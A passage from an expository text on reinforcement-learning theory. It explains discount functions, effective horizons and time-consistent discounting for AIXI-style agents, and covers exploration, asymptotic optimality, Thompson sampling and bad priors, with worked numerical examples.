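The age t has dropped out, so the agent looks equally far ahead at every age. The ratio falls to 1/2 after ln 2/ln(1/γ) steps. This gives an effective horizon of 0.693/0.01005, or about 69 steps, for γ = 0.99, and 14 steps for γ = 0.95. At ε = 0.01, the γ = 0.99 agent's effective horizon was 459 steps.

One justification for these weights is that the agent might die. Suppose it survives each step with probability 0.99 and values every reward it lives to receive equally. The probability that it is alive ten steps from now is 0.99^10, or 0.904, so a reward due then is worth 0.904 times as much as the same reward now. Maximising expected total reward in a world with this risk is the same as maximising geometrically discounted reward in a world without it. The 69 steps are the agent's half-life, and it will collect 100 more rewards on average, counting the one due now. Semimeasures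 can produce the same effect. If an environment loses one per cent of its probability at every step, the recursive value function discounts its rewards by 0.99 per step, even if the designer adds no discount.

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, add that geometric discounting also models a fixed interest rate and keeps the mathematics simple.

Other survival chances lead to other discount functions. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) studies an agent that doesn't know when an episode will end, and gives the h-th step the weight

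γ(h) = probability that the episode lasts at least h steps

The sum of these weights is the average length of an episode, so requiring a finite sum means requiring a finite average length. The sum is infinite for weights of 1/(1 + h) but finite for weights of h^(−p) with any p above 1. A fixed lifetime corresponds to no risk of death until step m and certain death immediately after it.

Hutter objects to geometric discounting because γ introduces a time scale, 1/(1 − γ), that is as arbitrary as the lifetime m. For every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one. For example, looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Moving γ closer to 1 lengthens the horizon, but in the limit it leads to the same problems as an infinite lifetime.

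### Horizons that grow with age

Power discounting gives step t the weight t^(−p), with p above 1. The case p = 2 is easiest to work out with the nearly identical weights 1/(t(t + 1)). Each of these equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), so when we add them up from step t onward, everything cancels except the first term:

Γ_t = 1/t

The remaining weight halves when the age doubles, so an agent of age t looks exactly t steps ahead. With weights of 1/t² the result is about the same, since the remaining weight falls from 0.105 at age 10 to 0.051 at age 20. An agent that looks t steps ahead is more short-sighted at age 10 than the geometric agent with γ = 0.99, which looks 69 steps ahead at every age. By age 1,000 it is more far-sighted, looking 1,000 steps ahead.

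The gap is wider if we count more of the future. At ε = 0.01, weights of 1/(t(t + 1)) give an effective horizon of 99t, which is 99,000 steps at age 1,000, compared with 459 for the geometric agent. With these weights, a planner that searches to its effective horizon has to search deeper as it ages.

We can also read these weights as survival chances. An agent that reaches age t has a 2/(t + 2) chance of dying before the next step, which is 17 per cent at age 10 and 0.2 per cent at age 1,000. This risk falls as the agent ages, so its expected remaining lifetime grows.

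Power discounting appeals to Hutter because it sets no time scale in advance. The agent's horizon is a multiple of the time it has lived, and he remarks that people of age k rarely plan more than about k years ahead. But the designer still has to pick p, which determines the multiple. The effective horizon is about (2^(1/(p−1)) − 1) × t, which is 0.4t for p = 3, t for p = 2 and 1,023t for p = 1.1.

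A growing horizon also makes it harder to prove things about an agent. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes a universal agent that doesn't rely on a model of its environment. It extends its results beyond geometric discounting only to weights that fall faster than a geometric sequence. Such weights keep the effective horizon below a fixed bound at every age, which power discounting doesn't do.

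### The universal discount

Hutter prefers the universal discount, which gives step t the weight 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs t. AIXI weights its environments in a similar way. In both cases there are infinitely many weights, but their sum is finite.

The universal discount gives step t a weight of at most 1/t for most t, and never less than c/(t log² t) for some positive constant c. Its weights therefore shrink about as slowly as they can while their sum stays finite. Weights of 1/(t ln² t) already give an effective horizon of about t² steps, and the effective horizon of the universal discount grows faster than any computable function of t.

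Hutter gives several reasons for this choice. It is the most far-sighted discount that has a finite total and that a program can approximate from below. Leike and Hutter's results on the computability of AIXI also require these two properties. It introduces no time scale and no multiple of the agent's age. He accepts that a power discount might be enough in practice, but he dislikes limiting a theoretical agent's horizon from the start.

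His last reason is that an agent with the universal discount can imitate more short-sighted ones. If the designer wants the behaviour that geometric discounting produces, the environment can give smaller and smaller rewards, so that reward times weight falls geometrically. The reverse doesn't work, because making a geometric agent far-sighted would take ever larger rewards, and rewards can't exceed 1.

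No program can compute K(t), so a designer who uses the universal discount can't work out exactly how much to shrink the rewards. The weights are also very uneven. Step 2^1000, for example, has a short description and therefore a much larger weight than most steps near it. An agent with this discount would go out of its way to receive its reward at a time that is easy to describe. Because the weights sometimes rise with time, we can't interpret them as the agent's chances of still being alive, which never rise.

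| Choice | Weight of reward at step t | Effective horizon at age t, for ε = 1/2 | What the designer has to pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to step m, then 0 | (m − t + 1)/2 | m |
| Moving horizon | 1 for the next h steps, then 0 | h/2 | h |
| Geometric | γ^t | ln 2/ln(1/γ) | γ |
| Power | t^(−p) | about (2^(1/(p−1)) − 1) × t | p |
| Universal | 2^(−K(t)) | grows faster than any computable function | the programming language |

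AIXI already needs a programming language to assign weights to environments, so the universal discount adds no new kind of choice. But K(t) depends on the language, and for any particular t its value can differ greatly between languages.

### Which agents keep to their plans

An agent is time consistent if the policy that looks best to it now will still look best later. Such an agent can still learn, because a policy specifies what to do after every history, including surprising ones. Leike points out that a Bayes-optimal agent does what it planned to do for whatever history it reaches, provided its discounting is consistent. Maximising reward after updating the weights of the environments is the same as following the part of the original plan that applies to the evidence so far.

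To find out which discount functions are consistent, Lattimore and Hutter let the weights depend on the agent's age. Write d_k(t) for the weight that the agent gives, at age k, to reward at step t. They first published their answer in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011): the agent is time consistent in every environment exactly when, for each age k, there is a positive number c_k such that

d_k(t) = c_k × d_1(t) for all t ≥ k

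In other words, the agent may multiply all its weights by the same number as it ages, but it may not change their proportions.

Such an agent keeps to its plan because multiplying every weight by the same number does not change which policy is best. It only multiplies the value of every policy by that number.

The proof of the converse constructs, for any other agent, an environment in which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that step 20 has 0.9 times the weight of step 10 when the agent is at age 1, but only 0.5 times the weight when it is at age 10. The agent can choose between a reward of 0.7 at step 10 and a reward of 1 at step 20. At age 1 it plans to wait, because 0.9 is more than 0.7, but at age 10 it takes the earlier reward, because 0.7 is more than 0.5. Whenever the ratio changes with age, an earlier reward between the two ratios causes a similar reversal.

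The condition is easier to understand if the weights are read as chances of survival. If d_1(t) is the chance of living until step t, then an agent that has reached step k has a chance of d_1(t)/d_1(k) of living until t, which satisfies the condition with c_k = 1/d_1(k). An agent that updates its weights this way as it survives is therefore consistent.

In economics, discount weights usually depend only on the delay, t − k. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only consistent choice of this kind. This follows from Lattimore and Hutter's condition. If only the delay matters, then d_2(t + 1) = d_1(t). If the agent is also consistent, then d_2(t + 1) = c_2 × d_1(t + 1). So d_1(t + 1) = d_1(t)/c_2, which means each weight is the same fraction of the one before. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) expresses the condition as a requirement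 that the rate at which a person would trade consumption at one future date for consumption at another not change merely because time passes.

A moving horizon fails the test. With a two-step window, an agent gives step 3 a weight of 0 at age 1 and a weight of 1 at age 2, and no multiplier turns 0 into 1. All the other choices in the table pass because they give each step a weight that doesn't change as the agent ages.

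Raising γ as the agent gets older also makes it inconsistent, even though it discounts geometrically at every moment. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) studies such agents and compares them to a young person who knows from watching older people that their own discounting will change in middle age. A power discount lets the horizon grow without this problem, because at age 1 the agent already gives steps 1,000 and 1,001 nearly equal weights, in exactly the same ratio it will use when it reaches step 1,000.

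### A reversal of preference

Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward delayed by D the weight 1/(1 + κD), where a larger κ makes the agent more short-sighted. Economists often use it to model people. Lattimore and Hutter cite a 1994 experiment in which many people preferred $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but preferred $20 now to $50 in three weeks.

Hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1 per week reproduces this pattern. Suppose that the agent will be able to take 20 at some date or wait another three weeks for 50:

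| Weeks until the 20 is available | Discounted value of the 20 | Discounted value of the 50 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 0.13 | 0.31 | the 50 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.57 | the 50 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | neither |
| 0 | 20 | 12.5 | the 20 |

For almost three years the agent plans to wait for the 50. In the last week it switches to the earlier payment, although it has learned nothing new about either one. The three extra weeks are a small part of the delay when both payments are far off, but they make up most of it in the last week.

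An agent that discounts geometrically compares 20 with 50 × γ³, however far away the payments are. With γ = 0.8 per week, the 50 is worth 25.6 when the 20 becomes available, so the agent always prefers to wait. With γ = 0.7, the 50 is worth 17.2, so the agent always prefers the 20.

In the survival interpretation, the hyperbolic agent assigns itself a risk of dying that is highest in the near future and falls with time. This would be consistent if the risk fell as the agent got older, but the agent restarts the calculation every week, so the high-risk period always begins now.

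### Discounting that is almost consistent

Rounding errors or a limit on search depth can make any real agent slightly inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter show that small inconsistencies do little damage. They measure the loss by comparing the agent's actual behaviour with the plan it preferred at age 1, using its weights at age 1. Each time the agent ages by one step, its weights for the remaining future change by some total amount. The loss is at most the sum of these changes up to the point where no further reward matters.

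Suppose that an agent discounts with γ = 0.99 but can search only 459 steps ahead. This gives it a moving horizon, and each step forward adds only one distant reward to the search, with a weight of at most 0.01. The total loss is at most about 1, and the most the agent could have collected within its first window is 98. Cutting off a search at the effective horizon therefore loses at most about one per cent, and the errors don't build up over time.

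Without discounting, the same window offers no such protection. Every step adds a reward with a weight of 1 to the window, so after 458 steps the bound allows the agent to lose practically everything. Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment and a set of changing weights for which the loss comes arbitrarily close to the bound, so this isn't just a weakness of the proof.

### Planning around one's later selves

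An agent with inconsistent weights can do better if it knows that its weights will change. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a recovering alcoholic who becomes short-sighted in the evenings and so pours the alcohol away in the morning.

To make this precise, they treat the agent as a series of players in a game, one for each time step. Each player chooses only the action at its own step and judges the outcome by its own weights. The agent then looks for a *sub-game perfect equilibrium*, a policy that no player would gain by departing from at its own step, after any history, if all the others follow it.

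In their example, the agent has three possible reward sequences. If it first takes the action "down", it gets a reward of 4 and then nothing. If it takes "right", it gets a reward of 1 and then a choice between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3. At step 1 the agent weights the three steps 2, 1 and 2. At step 2 it weights the last two steps 3 and 1.

| Rewards | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
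|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | no longer available |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

An agent that doesn't expect to change its mind goes right, hoping for the sequence worth 9. At step 2 it prefers the immediate 3, and ends up with a sequence that was worth only 5 to it at the start. An agent that foresees this change works backwards from the last choice, sees that going right will lead to the 5, and goes down to get 8 instead. It can't get the 9 because it can't bind itself in advance to a choice at step 2.

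Now suppose the tempting reward at step 2 is 1 instead of 3. The player at step 2 then prefers to wait, since waiting is worth 6 and giving in is worth 3, so the first player goes right and gets the 9. The agent has switched from the first sequence in the table to the third, although neither sequence has changed. No agent that maximises a fixed weighted sum of rewards would make this switch. Lattimore and Hutter use a similar pair of cases to prove that a policy of this kind can differ from the best policy for every possible discount function.

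Lattimore and Hutter also prove that at least one such policy exists in every environment, as long as rewards in the distant future matter less and less. But there may be several, yielding different rewards. Suppose an agent has an undiscounted window of two steps and can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. If the next player is going to collect, the current one should wait for the slightly larger reward. If the next player is going to wait, the current one should collect now, because it can get no other reward within its window. So the players must alternate. In one equilibrium the players at odd steps would collect, and the agent receives 1/2. In the other the players at even steps would collect, and it receives 2/3. Here the first player can select the second equilibrium by waiting, but there is no general rule for choosing between equilibria.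 Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to use consistent discounting from the start.

### The AIXIjs experiments

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tests how discounting changes an agent's behaviour. The experiments use AIXIjs, an open-source simulator that runs AIXI and related agents in a web browser. John Aslanides describes the simulator in his thesis, *AIXIjs* (2017).

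The agent was AIμ, so it had nothing to learn. At every step it had two actions. One yielded a reward of 4 and returned it to the starting state. The other yielded nothing until the agent had taken it six times in a row, when it yielded 1,000. Over 200 steps, an agent that always takes the small reward collects about 800, and an agent that always goes for the large one collects 33,000.

The agent planned by sampling possible futures, using the same search method as MC-AIXI-CTW. It looked ten steps ahead with 10,000 samples per decision, except under power discounting, where it looked seven steps ahead with 100,000 samples. Lamont and colleagues counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier.

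| Discount | Setting | What the agent did | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ up to 0.4 | always took the small reward | 792 |
| Geometric | γ = 0.5 | switched back and forth | not reported |
| Geometric | γ from 0.6 | always went for the large reward | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic | κ from 1.0 to 1.6 | always took the small reward | 792 |
| Hyperbolic | κ = 1.8 | always took the small reward, but planned to stop at the next step | 792 |
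| Hyperbolic | κ from 2.0 to 3.0 | always went for the large reward | 33,000 |
| Power | p = 1.01 | took the small reward for about 100 steps, then mixed the two, then went only for the large one | 15,412 |

At every step, the agent with κ = 1.8 planned to take the small reward once more and then go for the large one, so it never went for the large one. All 200 of its actions were inconsistent with the plan from the step before, and Lamont and colleagues describe it as "eternally procrastinating". They found no inconsistent actions in any other run, so inconsistent weights don't lead to a change of plan in every environment. Lattimore and Hutter similarly observe that game-playing programs use moving horizons all the time but rarely seem to suffer from them, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

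The thresholds in the table are harder to accept, because they don't fit the paper's formulas. A larger κ should make the agent more short-sighted, but here it made it more far-sighted. At κ = 1.8, setting off immediately is worth 1,000/(1 + 5 × 1.8) = 100, while taking one small reward first is worth 4 + 1,000/(1 + 6 × 1.8) = 88.7. An exact planner would therefore set off immediately, as it would for every other κ in the experiment. It would do the same under power discounting with p = 1.01, where the large reward is worth 164 at step 1 and waiting one step reduces the total to 144.

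The sampling planner may have caused the difference. Lamont and colleagues report that the planner's exploration setting can overwhelm the agent's estimates when the discounted rewards are small, and they had to change the planner's settings for power discounting.

Exact planners can show both kinds of behaviour in this environment, but at other settings. With κ = 10, setting off at once is worth 1,000/51 = 19.6, taking one small reward first is worth 4 + 1,000/61 = 20.4, and taking two first is worth 18.4. The agent therefore plans to take one more small reward and then set off. At the next step it faces the same values, so it makes the same plan again and never sets off.

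With power discounting and p = 4, an exact planner also begins by putting off the large reward. At step 2, setting off is worth 1,000/7^4 = 0.42, and taking one more small reward first is worth 4/2^4 + 1,000/8^4 = 0.49, so it waits. At step 3, setting off is worth 0.24 and waiting is worth 0.20, so it sets off. It had planned this from step 1, because each step's weight is fixed and the agent therefore ranks the same plans the same way at every age.

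## How the horizon changes exploration and learning

The horizon also determines how much an agent will give up for information. Suppose it can pull one of two levers at each step. The safe lever pays 1 with a known probability of 0.6. The unknown lever could have any probability of paying between 0 and 1, all equally likely at the start, so its chance of paying next is again (w + 1)/(n + 2) after w payouts in n pulls. The agent doesn't discount. The best totals it can expect are:

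| Steps left | Safe lever first | Unknown lever first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 1.133 |
| 3 | 1.800 | 1.783 |
| 4 | 2.400 | 2.433 |

With four steps left, the agent tries the unknown lever. If the pull fails, it takes the safe lever for the other three steps, which are worth 1.8. If it pays, the chance of another payout rises to 2/3 and the agent pulls again. Another payout raises the chance to 3/4, and the last two steps are then worth 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 1.5. A failure instead lowers it to 1/2, and two safe pulls are worth 1.2. The three steps after an initial payout are therefore worth 2/3 + 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 1.2 = 2.067, and the total is

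0.5 + 0.5 × 2.067 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 2.433

Trying the unknown lever lowers the expected reward on the first step by 0.1, regardless of the horizon. The information gained raises the expected reward on later steps by 0.033 with two steps left, 0.083 with three and 0.133 with four. An agent with a moving horizon of three steps therefore never tries the unknown lever, even if it runs for a million steps. Geometric discounting has a similar threshold, since the unknown lever's Gittins index is 0.56 for γ = 0.5 and 0.70 for γ = 0.9.

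In 2000 Hutter suggested that most, if not all, problems of balancing exploration against reward disappear if the horizon is long enough, the prior is general enough, or both. But he had a reservation about long horizons, because the mixture's predictions are reliable only for an agent that has already run for much longer than its horizon, and an agent with an unlimited horizon can never do that. The lever example supports his suggestion, but it shows only that a longer horizon makes the agent start exploring.

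### Giving up on the better lever

Suppose the unknown lever pays 80 per cent of the time. An agent with γ = 0.99 tries it, but if the first two pulls both fail, which has a 4 per cent chance of happening, the lever's index drops to 0.57 and the agent goes back to the safe lever. It then learns nothing more about the unknown lever, and because it looks equally far ahead at every age, it never switches back and loses 0.2 per step forever. Raising γ makes the agent more patient, but for any fixed γ below 1, some run of early failures is long enough to make it abandon the lever permanently.

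A horizon that grows with age can lead the agent to try the arm again after those two failures. With γ = 0.99, the next 20 steps carry 18 per cent of the remaining weight at any age. On the scale from 0 to 1, spending them on the arm would lose the agent 0.064 on average and gain it only 0.003 through better later choices. With the power weights 1/(t(t + 1)), the next 20 steps carry only 0.2 per cent of the remaining weight at age 10,000. The same 20 pulls would then lose 0.0007 and gain 0.004, so they are worth making.

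Hutter turned this idea into a theorem in 2002. He calls a policy *self-optimising* for a class of environments if, in every environment of the class, its value from the current step onward converges to the value AIμ would get from there. He proved that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy is too.

The proof rests on a short inequality. Suppose some method loses Δ compared with AIμ, averaged over the candidates with the agent's weights. No policy has a lower average loss than the Bayes-optimal one, so its average loss is at most Δ. Its loss in environment ν contributes w_ν times that loss to the average, so

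loss in ν ≤ Δ/w_ν

If environment ν has a weight of 0.01 and the other method's average loss Δ is 0.0001, the Bayes-optimal policy loses at most 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01 in ν. If ν is the true environment, its weight almost surely does not shrink to 0, so this bound shrinks to 0 as Δ does.

Hutter applied the theorem to *ergodic* MDPs, in which some policy visits every state infinitely often. For a lifetime of m steps, a simple method is to take random actions for about m^(2/3) steps, estimate the transition probabilities, and then follow the best policy for those estimates. With a lifetime of a million steps, this means exploring for 10,000 steps, or one per cent of the total. The error in the estimates is then also about one per cent, ignoring constants that depend on the MDP. The average loss per step is therefore proportional to m^(−1/3). For a finite list of ergodic MDPs, the Bayes-optimal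 agent does at least this well, up to a constant.

With discounting, Hutter requires the weights to have a finite sum and the ratio γ_{t+1}/γ_t to approach 1. Any fixed number of exploratory steps then takes up a shrinking share of the remaining weight. Weights of 1/t² meet both requirements, but geometric weights fail the second because their ratio stays at γ < 1.

### Heaven and hell

Self-optimising policies don't exist for every class of environments. In Hutter's heaven-and-hell example, described earlier, the first action fixes the reward at 1 or 0 forever. No policy is self-optimising for this pair of environments, because the agent must choose before it has any evidence about which action leads to which reward. A longer lifetime doesn't help it choose, and increases the total reward the agent loses if it chooses wrongly.

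A long horizon does help if the agent can gather evidence before the irreversible step, because it can make the agent willing to give up reward for information. Suppose the agent could spend its first step, without reward, reading a sign that tells it which action is safe. With a lifetime of 1,000 steps, reading the sign earns 999 and guessing earns 500 on average. With a lifetime of one step, the agent would guess, because reading the sign would earn nothing.

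### How AIXI stops exploring

AIXI can also fail in environments where every mistake can be repaired. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally, on average over time, in every computable environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. He showed that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments, and that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can achieve this kind of optimality in every computable environment.

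A class of environments from *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) shows how this can happen, though the paper uses it for another purpose. In a slightly simplified version, the agent can collect a reward of 1/2 at every step or try a door. Behind the door is a reward of 1 at every step, but if the door is locked, the attempt takes three steps and earns nothing. The environment in which the door never unlocks has a weight of 1/2, and the one in which it unlocks at step k has a weight of 2^(−k−1).

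A failed attempt at step 6 rules out every candidate in which the door has unlocked by then. The candidates in which it unlocks later now have a total weight of 1/65, so the agent could gain at most 0.008 by trying again. With γ = 0.99, it would lose about 0.015 if it failed again. The agent therefore never tries the door again, and if the door unlocks at step 100, the agent misses half of the available reward forever. A horizon a hundred times longer, with γ = 0.9999, makes little difference, since a failed attempt at step 12 or later would still be the last.

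The agent has made no error by its own standards, because it gives a weight of 2^(−101) to the possibility that a door unlocks at step 100. Experience won't correct the agent either. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take.

With power weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), the agent returns to the door, as Hutter's theorem implies, because giving up three steps matters less and less to it as it ages. After a failure at step 6, it would try again at about age 400. After another failure, it would wait until about age 10^121, so convergence in the limit can be almost useless in practice.

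### Optimality in the limit

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any agent, Bayesian or not, could learn to act optimally in all deterministic computable environments. They compare the agent with AIμ from the history that the agent itself has produced:

- *Strong asymptotic optimality* requires the gap between their values to shrink to 0.
- *Weak asymptotic optimality* requires only the average of the gap over time to shrink to 0, so the agent may go on making serious mistakes for a vanishing fraction of the time.

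No deterministic policy is strongly optimal for any computable discount function with a finite sum. In an environment where "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0, a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop taking "down" in unbroken runs that carry a quarter of its remaining discount weight, which is 29 steps for γ = 0.99. If the environment instead rewards such a run, from that time on, by paying 1 for every further "down", the agent never finds out, because it no longer makes such runs and sees the same percepts as before. It gets at most 1/2, while an agent that always took "down" from then on would get at least 3/4.

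Weak optimality is possible with geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter's agent keeps a list of all candidate environments and usually follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history. At step t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of log t random actions. The bursts grow longer because some discoveries take many steps in a row. With natural logarithms, the agent explores for only about 95 of the first million steps on average.

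Such an agent learns extremely slowly. With γ = 0.99, the proof relies on bursts of 459 steps to find improvements of a few per cent, and bursts don't get that long until about step 10^199. The agent also isn't computable. Lattimore and Hutter showed that no computable deterministic policy can be weakly optimal, using an environment like the one in the proof that AIXI is incomputable.

For weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), even weak optimality is impossible. The agent's horizon is as long as its age, so a reward can depend on completing an experiment that runs from step t to step 2t. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 1/4. If the agent keeps conducting such experiments with "down", each one leaves its average value so far at least 1/64 below the optimum, so the average never converges to it. If the agent stops, it does badly in an otherwise identical environment where the next such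 experiment would have led to a reward of 1. Always taking "down" would be worth at least 5/8 there, and the agent gets at most 1/2.

This seems to contradict Hutter's 2002 result, which favours a growing horizon and excludes geometric discounting, but the two results concern different environments. In an ergodic MDP, the time needed to learn the transition probabilities doesn't depend on the agent's horizon, so learning takes up a smaller share of a longer horizon. Among all computable environments, some have rewards that take about as long to reach as the agent's horizon, so an agent with a longer horizon also needs longer experiments. The two results also use different standards of optimality. An agent with geometric discounting that keeps exploring does worse than optimal whenever it explores, which rules out self-optimisation but not weak optimality.

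Lattimore and Hutter expected their positive result to extend to horizons that grow more slowly than the logarithm of age, and their negative one to horizons that grow at least in proportion to age. Lattimore later proposed *BayesExp*, which interrupts Bayes-optimal behaviour with phases in which the agent maximises the information it expects to gain. Leike and colleagues report that BayesExp is weakly optimal in classes of stochastic environments too, if the horizon grows more slowly than age.

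### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed for levers in 1933, explores by drawing a candidate at random. The version that Leike and colleagues study repeats two steps:

1. Draw one environment according to the current weights.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, H_t(ε_t) steps, where ε_t shrinks towards 0 as the agent ages.

For γ = 0.99, the agent follows each policy for 459 steps when ε_t is 0.01 and for 917 when it is 0.0001. This gives the agent time to carry out a plan and collect its reward. If the agent drew a new environment at every step, it might keep abandoning plans halfway.

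A Thompson agent doesn't compare the value of information with the reward it gives up to get it. With the safe and unknown levers, its first draw has a 40 per cent chance of giving the unknown lever a probability above 0.6. If that happens, the agent pulls that lever, even with only one step left. After two failures, each new draw still has a 6.4 per cent chance of making the agent try the lever again. In the door example with γ = 0.99, after a failure at step 6, each draw has a 1 in 65 chance of producing another candidate with a door that unlocks, so the agent would take about 30,000 steps on average to draw one.

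Leike and colleagues proved that this agent is asymptotically optimal *in mean*, which means that its expected gap to AIμ shrinks to 0 in every environment of a countable class, including stochastic ones. This holds even if the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, a case in which no deterministic policy can be weakly optimal. The two results are compatible because optimality in mean allows infinitely many long mistakes as long as their probability goes to 0.

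The agent isn't strongly optimal. In the door example, it must try the door infinitely often because the door may have unlocked since the last attempt. Each time, it commits to a second step, although turning back would be better if the door is locked, and it loses at least (γ − γ²)/2. Whether any randomised policy could be strongly optimal was still an open question in 2016.

These guarantees compare the agent with AIμ from its current situation, so they ignore earlier damage. In hell every action is equally bad, so an agent that enters it counts as optimal from then on. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because one of them might contain a hidden reward. An agent that sensibly avoids traps may therefore fail this standard.

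*Regret* does count past mistakes. It is the difference between the total undiscounted reward of the best policy for the true environment and that of the agent. Leike and colleagues show that the Thompson agent's regret per step goes to 0 under two conditions:

- The environment must be *recoverable*. Even after the worst possible behaviour up to step t, switching to the best policy must regain almost all of the value from that point on, with a gap that vanishes as t grows.
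- The discount weights must be positive and never rise, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than age. With a horizon proportional to age, the agent could spend a constant fraction of its life on failed experiments.

Geometric discounting meets the condition on weights but makes recoverability very demanding. The agent's horizon stays fixed, so the environment has to allow faster and faster recovery. Weights of e^(−√t)/√t are a compromise, because the horizon grows, which makes recovery easier, but it grows more slowly than the agent's age. At ε = 0.01, the effective horizon is about 940 steps at age 10,000 and 9,200 at age 1,000,000.

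Thompson sampling can also explore far too much. For example, suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.995, and there are 100 others, of which one always gives 1 and the rest give nothing. With γ = 0.99, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first lever and loses 0.5 over 100 steps compared with AIμ. A Thompson agent always draws a candidate in which one of the other levers is best, so it tries about 50 of them before it finds the right one. Even if it spent only one step on each, it would lose about 50.

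### Priors that defeat any amount of planning

Hutter also hoped that a sufficiently general prior would help. AIXI's prior is as general as a prior over computable environments can be, because it gives each of them a positive weight. But the size of each weight depends on the programming language used to define the prior, and Leike and Hutter constructed languages that make AIXI behave absurdly.

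Their *indifference prior* applies to an agent with a finite lifetime m. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. In the new language, every program starts with a key of m bits, followed by an ordinary program. At each step, the computer reads the next bit of the key. If the bit is 0, it passes the agent's action to the ordinary program unchanged, and if the bit is 1, it passes the other action instead. For each ordinary program, all 2^m keys have the same weight.

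Suppose m = 1 and action 1 yields a reward with probability 0.9, while action 0 does so with probability 0.1. Half the weight is on keys that swap the actions, so each action yields a reward with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. With a longer lifetime, the agent might learn something about the ordinary program, but the next bit of the key is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every action therefore has the same value after every history, so every policy is Bayes-optimal and the agent's actions depend only on how it breaks ties.

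Leike and Hutter acknowledge that this language is unnatural, since even its shortest program is longer than m bits. The key also runs out after m steps. If the designer keeps the language and extends the lifetime, the later actions reach the program unscrambled and the theorem no longer holds. A longer horizon can prevent this failure, but not if the designer chooses the language after the lifetime.

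There is no such fix for their *dogmatic prior*. For any computable policy π and small number ε, this prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture as long as the agent follows π, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. The usual mixture gets only ε times as much weight. While the agent follows π, the two make identical predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio of their weights. Departing from π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), because only the usual mixture offers any reward after that. The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects a value greater than ε from doing so.

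If π is "always take the safe lever" and ε is 0.01, the agent keeps taking the safe lever as long as it expects about 0.6 per step, however good the other lever is. This prior gives positive weight to every computable environment, so a general prior doesn't by itself ensure exploration. The result holds for every discount function with a finite sum, because the punishment lasts as long as the agent's horizon. Leike and Hutter conclude that a Bayesian agent doesn't explore enough to lose the bias of its prior. One remedy they suggest is to add an exploration component, as BayesExp does.

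## Why an immortal agent can postpone reward for ever

The longer an agent's horizon, the more immediate reward it gives up for later reward. Normally the horizon also sets a point after which waiting no longer increases the agent's total reward. An immortal agent has no such point, because it has no last step and doesn't discount, so in some environments it never collects any reward. This can happen even in a simple, deterministic environment that the agent knows completely, so bad priors and poor exploration don't explain the failure.

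### A prize that grows

Hutter gave the simplest example in his 2006 paper on discounting. At each step, the agent can wait, which earns nothing, or collect. If it first collects at step k, it receives a reward of 1 − 1/k and can earn nothing more. The reward is 0 at step 1, 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100.

An agent with lifetime m does best to collect at its last step. With a lifetime of 100 it gets 0.99, and with a lifetime of a million it gets 0.999999. At any step k, the best action for an agent with a lifetime above k is therefore to wait. If we let the lifetime grow without limit and, at each step, take the action that the best policies settle on, we get an agent that always waits. It earns nothing, although it could have earned a reward arbitrarily close to 1.

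From step 100 onward, waiting can increase the prize by at most 0.01, however long the agent holds out. But without discounting, delay doesn't reduce a reward's value, so even a gain of a billionth justifies waiting another step. Hutter thinks indifference between early and late reward may be acceptable for an agent with a finite lifetime but can be catastrophic for one with an infinite lifetime.

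### A short window that keeps moving

A short-sighted agent can also postpone reward for ever if its window moves. Lattimore and Hutter's agent with a two-step window, described earlier as a series of players, faces nearly the same prize. Suppose that it doesn't foresee its own changes of mind. At step 2 it can have 0.5 now or 0.667 at step 3, so it waits, intending to collect at step 3. When step 3 comes, the window includes step 4, where the prize is worth 0.75, so the agent waits again. It does the same at every later step and never collects. At step 100, for example, it still prefers 0.9901 at the next step to 0.99 now.

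A wider window only changes the size of the reward that the agent keeps postponing. With a window of 1,000 steps, it plans at step 1 to collect 0.999 at step 1,000. At step 1,000, it plans instead to collect 0.9995 at step 1,999.

The agent with the moving window behaves just like the immortal one, but they wait for different reasons. The agent with the moving window always plans to collect soon and always drops the plan, like the earlier hyperbolic agent that kept planning to set off at the next step. It is time inconsistent, and it would get its 0.999 if it could bind itself to its first plan. The immortal agent gives every step the same weight at every age, so its weights pass Lattimore and Hutter's test for time consistency. But it never plans to collect at any particular step, so consistent weights are not enough to make an agent collect.

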